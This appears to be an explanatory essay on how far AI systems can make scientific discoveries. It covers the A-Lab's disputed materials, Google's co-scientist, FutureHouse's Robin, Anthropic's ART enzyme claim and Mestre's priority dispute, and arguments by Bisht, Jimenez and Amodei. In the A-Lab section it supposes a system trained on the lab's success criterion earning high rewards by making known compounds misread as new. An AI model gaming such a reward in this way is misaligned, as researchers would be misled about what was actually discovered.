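Researchers had chosen the 58 target compounds because calculations predicted they would be stable. A program trained on published recipes suggested which powders to mix and how hot to heat them. Robots mixed and heated the powders, then measured the product with X-rays. If the first recipes failed, another program proposed new ones based on the reactions observed so far. An attempt counted as a success if the A-Lab's software found that the target compound made up more than half of the product by weight.

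The software had to infer this from the X-rays. In a crystal, atoms form layers that repeat at regular distances, and X-rays reflect strongly only at certain angles:

λ = 2d sin θ

Here λ is the wavelength of the X-rays, d is the distance between layers, and θ is the angle between the rays and the layers. With a common wavelength of 1.54 ångströms, layers 4 ångströms apart give a peak at about 11.1 degrees. If the crystal contains two metals that alternate from one layer to the next, the pattern repeats only every 8 ångströms, which adds a peak at about 5.5 degrees. This extra peak is missing when the metals are mixed at random. The two versions have the same chemical formula and share most of their peaks, so a program can easily misidentify one as the other.

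In a re-analysis published in 2024, Leslie Schoop of Princeton University, Robert Palgrave of University College London and their colleagues examined 43 of the A-Lab's products and concluded that none was a new material. The most common mistake was to identify a known compound with randomly mixed metals as the ordered version that calculations had predicted, which probably happened with about two thirds of the products. In other cases, the compound was already known, or they thought the software's interpretation fitted the X-ray data too poorly to identify the product.

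The method of choosing targets made this mistake likely. The calculations assumed a temperature of absolute zero, where an ordered arrangement often has the lowest energy, but disordered arrangements become relatively more stable as the temperature rises. In a simple model, mixing two metals equally and at random lowers the free energy (the quantity that determines which form is stable) by kT ln 2 for each site that either metal can occupy. At 1,200 kelvin, a typical furnace temperature, this is about 0.07 electronvolts. If the ordered form's energy at absolute zero is lower by less than that per site, the furnace will tend to produce the disordered form.

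Gerbrand Ceder, one of the leaders of the A-Lab project, acknowledged that a person could analyse the X-ray data better than the software had, but he defended the work as a demonstration of what an autonomous laboratory can do. That is a reasonable defence of the robots, which mixed and heated hundreds of samples with little help, but it does not support the claim about new materials. A system trained to satisfy the A-Lab's criterion could have received high rewards for making known compounds that its software misidentified as new. Schoop, Palgrave and their colleagues thought better software for reading X-ray data would be valuable, so this weakness may be temporary.

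### Google's AI co-scientist and FutureHouse's Robin

Language models can propose hypotheses in many fields without a separate program for each. Google's AI co-scientist, announced in February 2025, uses several agents that propose hypotheses, criticise them and compare them in debates. It then ranks the hypotheses with Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players.

José Penadés and his colleagues at Imperial College London asked Google's AI co-scientist how certain pieces of DNA spread between very different species of bacteria, a question they had already answered in work they had not fully published. These pieces of DNA can build a virus-like shell but not a tail, the part that attaches to a bacterium. The researchers had discovered that the shells pick up tails from viruses that infect different species. After two days, the co-scientist's top-ranked hypothesis was the same.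 Penadés was so surprised that he asked Google whether it had access to his computer, and the company said no.

However, New Scientist reported that the system had received a 2023 paper in which the same group reported that these pieces of DNA steal tails from viruses. The remaining step was to infer that the tails could come from viruses of other species. Penadés said that everything had been published in separate pieces. Combining them is useful, but the researchers had chosen a question they knew had a good answer, and they did their experiments before the AI produced its hypothesis.

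In another test, Gary Peltz at Stanford University asked the co-scientist for ways to treat liver fibrosis, a build-up of scar tissue. It suggested three kinds of protein to target, and his laboratory then tested drugs aimed at them on small clumps of human liver tissue. Drugs for two of the three reduced scarring, while drugs for two targets that Peltz had chosen himself did not. This is a rare direct comparison with a human scientist, though far too small to show which is better in general. Steven O'Reilly, a scientist at the biotechnology company Alcyomics, told New Scientist that the successful drugs were already well known to reduce scarring.

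The nonprofit FutureHouse gave its system, Robin, more of the work. In 2025 its researchers asked Robin for a treatment for dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. Robin read the literature and proposed helping cells at the back of the eye clear away waste. It suggested drugs and a laboratory test for them. People did the experiments, and Robin analysed the data. After the first round, it proposed an experiment to find out how the best drug worked and suggested more drugs to try. The strongest was ripasudil, which doctors in Japan already used for glaucoma.

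Robin chose the mechanism and interpreted the results, which goes beyond optimising a fixed score. But researchers had already studied related drugs for the other, "wet" form of the disease, so the idea was less novel than it may seem. The experiments also measured how well cells in a dish cleared waste, which is only a proxy for saving a patient's sight. Plausible proxies can fail badly, as they did with the heart drugs encainide and flecainide, so only a clinical trial could show whether ripasudil helps patients.

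### The enzyme system Anthropic announced

In September 2026 Anthropic announced a discovery from its new biology laboratory. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) compares the discovery with the early history of CRISPR. Scientists first noticed CRISPR as an unusual repeated pattern in bacterial DNA, and it is now the basis of gene-editing medicines.

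Anthropic's scientists told Claude to look for new systems built around reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA (a molecule similar to DNA) into DNA. *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026), citing the company's preprint, reports that agents running Claude Mythos 5 worked through 949 sessions in 21.5 hours without human input. They collected about 200,000 groups of enzymes, scored 3,564 families of possible partner proteins and sent 19 reports to the scientists. One agent noticed a repeated pattern while reading the DNA beside an unusual enzyme in a virus that infects bacteria. It counted the repeats, compared them with known systems and searched the literature before writing its report.

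Anthropic calls the system ART, for array-associated reverse transcriptases. The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system* reports that earlier studies had identified the enzyme itself, and that Anthropic claims Claude was the first to recognise the repeats and a second protein as parts of the same system.

People did the laboratory work. According to Perfil's *Claude encontró una estructura genética de función desconocida en ciertos virus*, an Argentine news report, they put the repeated DNA into *E. coli* and found that it produced small RNA molecules. They found the same molecules in data from a 2022 experiment by other researchers. The preprint, which had not been peer-reviewed, does not show that the enzyme is active or that it uses these molecules. Feng Zhang, a pioneer of CRISPR, called the repeats "genuinely intriguing" in remarks Anthropic released,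 according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*.

A few days later, a biologist disputed that Claude had made the discovery on its own. Zimmer's *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* reports that Mario Rodríguez Mestre and his colleagues had studied the same systems for four years without publishing their findings. Mestre said they had found the RNA molecules and the second protein more than a year earlier. They had also used Claude for three years to write code and draft manuscripts, and had shared key findings with it. A Russian news report, The Insider's *«Открытые» ИИ Anthropic ферменты биолог Марио Родригес Местре четыре года изучал*, adds that Mestre, who works at the University of Copenhagen, had uploaded drafts of his thesis and that his group had used the same 2022 data.

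Mestre worried that Anthropic had trained later models on this material. Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on any user transcripts, that its biologists had no access to them, and that it knew of no earlier publication describing the system. Mestre's group had not published, so the last point is compatible with his account. But outsiders cannot check what was in the training data, and Zimmer notes that Anthropic did not describe its exact prompts. The company could provide better evidence by releasing the prompts and the agents' records, or by repeating the search with a model trained before Mestre shared his findings.

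If nothing leaked, Mestre's work makes the result more impressive in one way, because specialists had independently thought the same system worth years of study. But it also means Claude was not the first to find the system. The 21.5 hours cannot be compared directly with the four years, because Anthropic's figure covers only the computer search, and ART's function was still unknown when the company announced it.

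### What a battery material cannot tell a program

The division of work differed from case to case.

| Case | Problem | Criterion for success | Experiments | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | People | People | Robot | Adam, with some checks by people |
| Liverpool robot | People | People | Robot | Optimisation program |
| A-Lab | People | People | Robots | Software, disputed by other chemists |
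| Claude's binders | People | People | Outside laboratories | People |
| Co-scientist, liver fibrosis | People | People | People | People |
| Robin | People chose the disease, Robin the mechanism | Robin proposed the test | People | Robin |
| ART | People chose the enzymes, agents the leads | No fixed criterion | People | Agents read the DNA, people the laboratory results |

People chose the general problem every time. This fits the argument by Bisht and colleagues that current AI agents are useful partners but are not built for autonomous discovery in the natural sciences. Bisht and colleagues use the search for a solid battery electrolyte to illustrate the obstacles.

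The search has no single objective that a computer can calculate, because conductivity is only one of the properties a battery needs. Someone has to judge which property is holding the field back and which experiments the available equipment allows. Bisht and colleagues warn of the McNamara fallacy, which is measuring what is easy to measure and treating everything else as unimportant.

Much of the knowledge that would help is missing from the published papers that language models learn from. Several groups may have tried a family of materials and given up on it without reporting the failure. Researchers also seldom write down practical knowledge. An experienced chemist may know that a published recipe usually leaves an unwanted second compound in the sample, or that a surprisingly good measurement came from the shape of the sample.

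Laboratory feedback is also slow and ambiguous. Bisht and colleagues write that a quantum-mechanical calculation takes hours and gives only a proxy for a material's stability, while an attempt to make the material can take months. Even then, researchers have to interpret the measurements. A sample's resistance, R, depends on its thickness, L, its area, A, and its conductivity, σ:

R = L / (σA)

Suppose a simulation predicts that a material has a conductivity of 0.001 siemens per centimetre. A disc of it 0.1 centimetres thick with an area of 1 square centimetre should then have a resistance of 100 ohms, but the researchers measure 200. The material may conduct only half as well as predicted. Or the prediction may be right, and the extra 100 ohms may come from the boundaries between the tiny crystals in the disc or from its contact with the electrodes. The researchers would have reason to change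 the material in the first case and how they prepare it in the second. This is Duhem's problem again, since the measurement shows that an assumption is wrong but not which one.

Researchers can often separate these effects by measuring how the sample responds to alternating current at different frequencies, but interpreting the result takes experience. Bisht and colleagues think a system rewarded only for matching experiment to simulation might discard the material, whereas a scientist would use the discrepancy to improve the simulation. They also cite Ríos-García and colleagues' finding that agents often leave evidence unused.

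Human scientists face most of these obstacles too. New doctoral students have not read about unpublished failures either, and they learn practical skills by working beside people who have them. Bisht and colleagues reply that the right comparison is with science as a whole, where researchers check and correct one another. Consulting several AI models may provide less correction, because the models tend to propose similar ideas. This is a good argument against replacing a scientific community with copies of one model, but it is less relevant to whether a model could outperform an individual scientist within that community.

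Bisht and colleagues don't think the obstacles are permanent either. They suggest recording laboratory work on video with experts' comments, and requiring AI agents to register every hypothesis before testing it, so that failures can be used as training data. They also suggest training models on simulations, which give much faster feedback than a laboratory. But a simulation that ignores the boundaries between crystals would reward materials that fail in a real battery, so laboratories would still have to check what the models learned.

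### Whether automated laboratories can close the gap

Automated laboratories address several of these obstacles. They can work through the night and record every failure. The A-Lab tested about 350 recipes, and only 37 percent produced their targets, even by the laboratory's own generous count. Its records therefore contain many failures that human chemists might never have published. Adaptyv Bio, a laboratory company that helped test Claude's binders, expects the next phase to connect general models, specialised design programs and automated laboratories in one loop. The Insider reports that Anthropic is studying whether AI can run laboratory robots with little human involvement.

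Such laboratories still run experiments far more slowly than a computer can play games. The A-Lab tried about 20 recipes a day, and at that rate it would need more than 600 years to match the number of games AlphaGo Zero played in 72 hours. A system that already knows some chemistry should need far fewer experiments, and the Liverpool robot made a large improvement with only 688. But that robot had a reliable score, while the A-Lab misread X-ray measurements. More robots would have produced more measurements without making the A-Lab's interpretation of them more reliable.

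Jimenez, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery* that science increasingly suffers from a shortage of thinking, because researchers cannot read all the relevant results or consider all the possible theories. Even where physical experiments limit the pace of research, they argue, AI can compare earlier results with competing hypotheses and help to design a better next experiment. They describe a test in which Denario, a system that some of them developed, worked out on its own which hidden symmetries keep certain theories of gravity free of a mathematical defect. The test provides little evidence about experimental work, because the problem was in theoretical physics, where a wrong answer does not waste months of laboratory time.

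Jimenez and colleagues think AI is superb at exploring ideas that existing knowledge already puts within reach, which they call "the adjacent possible," a phrase borrowed from the biologist Stuart Kauffman. Such ideas may account for the overwhelming majority of papers. Jimenez and colleagues reserve the creation of new conceptual frameworks for human scientists at their best. Their view of AI's strengths fits the laboratory cases fairly well, since Robin and the co-scientist combined ideas already in the literature. Their view of its limits has less support, because they give historical examples of people creating frameworks but no evidence that a machine could not.

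### Amodei on the returns to intelligence

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, offered a way to think about these limits in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. Economists ask how much more a factory would produce with one more worker or machine, and Amodei asks how much faster a task would go with more intelligence. He lists several things that can limit the benefit:

- **The speed of the outside world.** Cells and animals grow at their own pace, however clever the person studying them.
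- **A lack of data.** Particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them, and greater intelligence might help mainly by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner.
- **Complexity.** Some systems are so chaotic that even a vastly more intelligent forecaster could predict them only slightly further ahead.
- **Human constraints.** Laws, clinical trials and people's habits slow down the use of new technology.
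- **The laws of physics.** No amount of intelligence can send a signal faster than light.

Amodei expects these limits to matter most at first, because over time an intelligent system can find ways around some of them, for example by designing a cell experiment to answer a question that used to require live animals. He predicted that powerful AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10 years. By powerful AI he meant millions of copies of a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and can direct laboratory work, so none of the cases above is a direct test of his prediction.

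Clinical trials are the hardest part to speed up. Amodei argues that they are slow partly because many drugs barely work. By a common rule of thumb, a trial comparing a drug with a placebo needs about 16/d² patients per group, where d is the drug's average benefit divided by the standard deviation of patients' results. A weak drug with d = 0.2 needs about 400 patients per group, while a strong one with d = 0.8 needs about 25. Better drugs could therefore be tested in much smaller trials. But if a drug is meant to prevent a disease that takes ten years to develop, even a small trial may have to last ten years, unless researchers can find an earlier measurement they trust to stand in for the disease.

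Amodei also points out that a small number of discoveries account for much of the progress in biology, and that the same people often make several of them. He infers that talent matters a great deal and that more of it would produce more discoveries. But successful scientists may also make repeat discoveries because they get better funding and attract better students, in which case extra intelligence would help less.

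CRISPR is one of Amodei's examples of a discovery that he thinks could have come years earlier. Researchers noticed the repeated DNA in 1987, but nobody turned the system into a gene-editing tool until 2012. Some of that delay was probably avoidable, but not all of it. The main clue to what CRISPR does came in 2005, when scientists found that the DNA between the repeats matched the DNA of viruses, and they could not have seen this until other researchers had sequenced enough viruses. ART is now roughly where CRISPR was in 1987, but with far more genetic data available. If a shortage of intelligence caused most of the delay with CRISPR, AI should help researchers find out what ART does in much less than 25 years.
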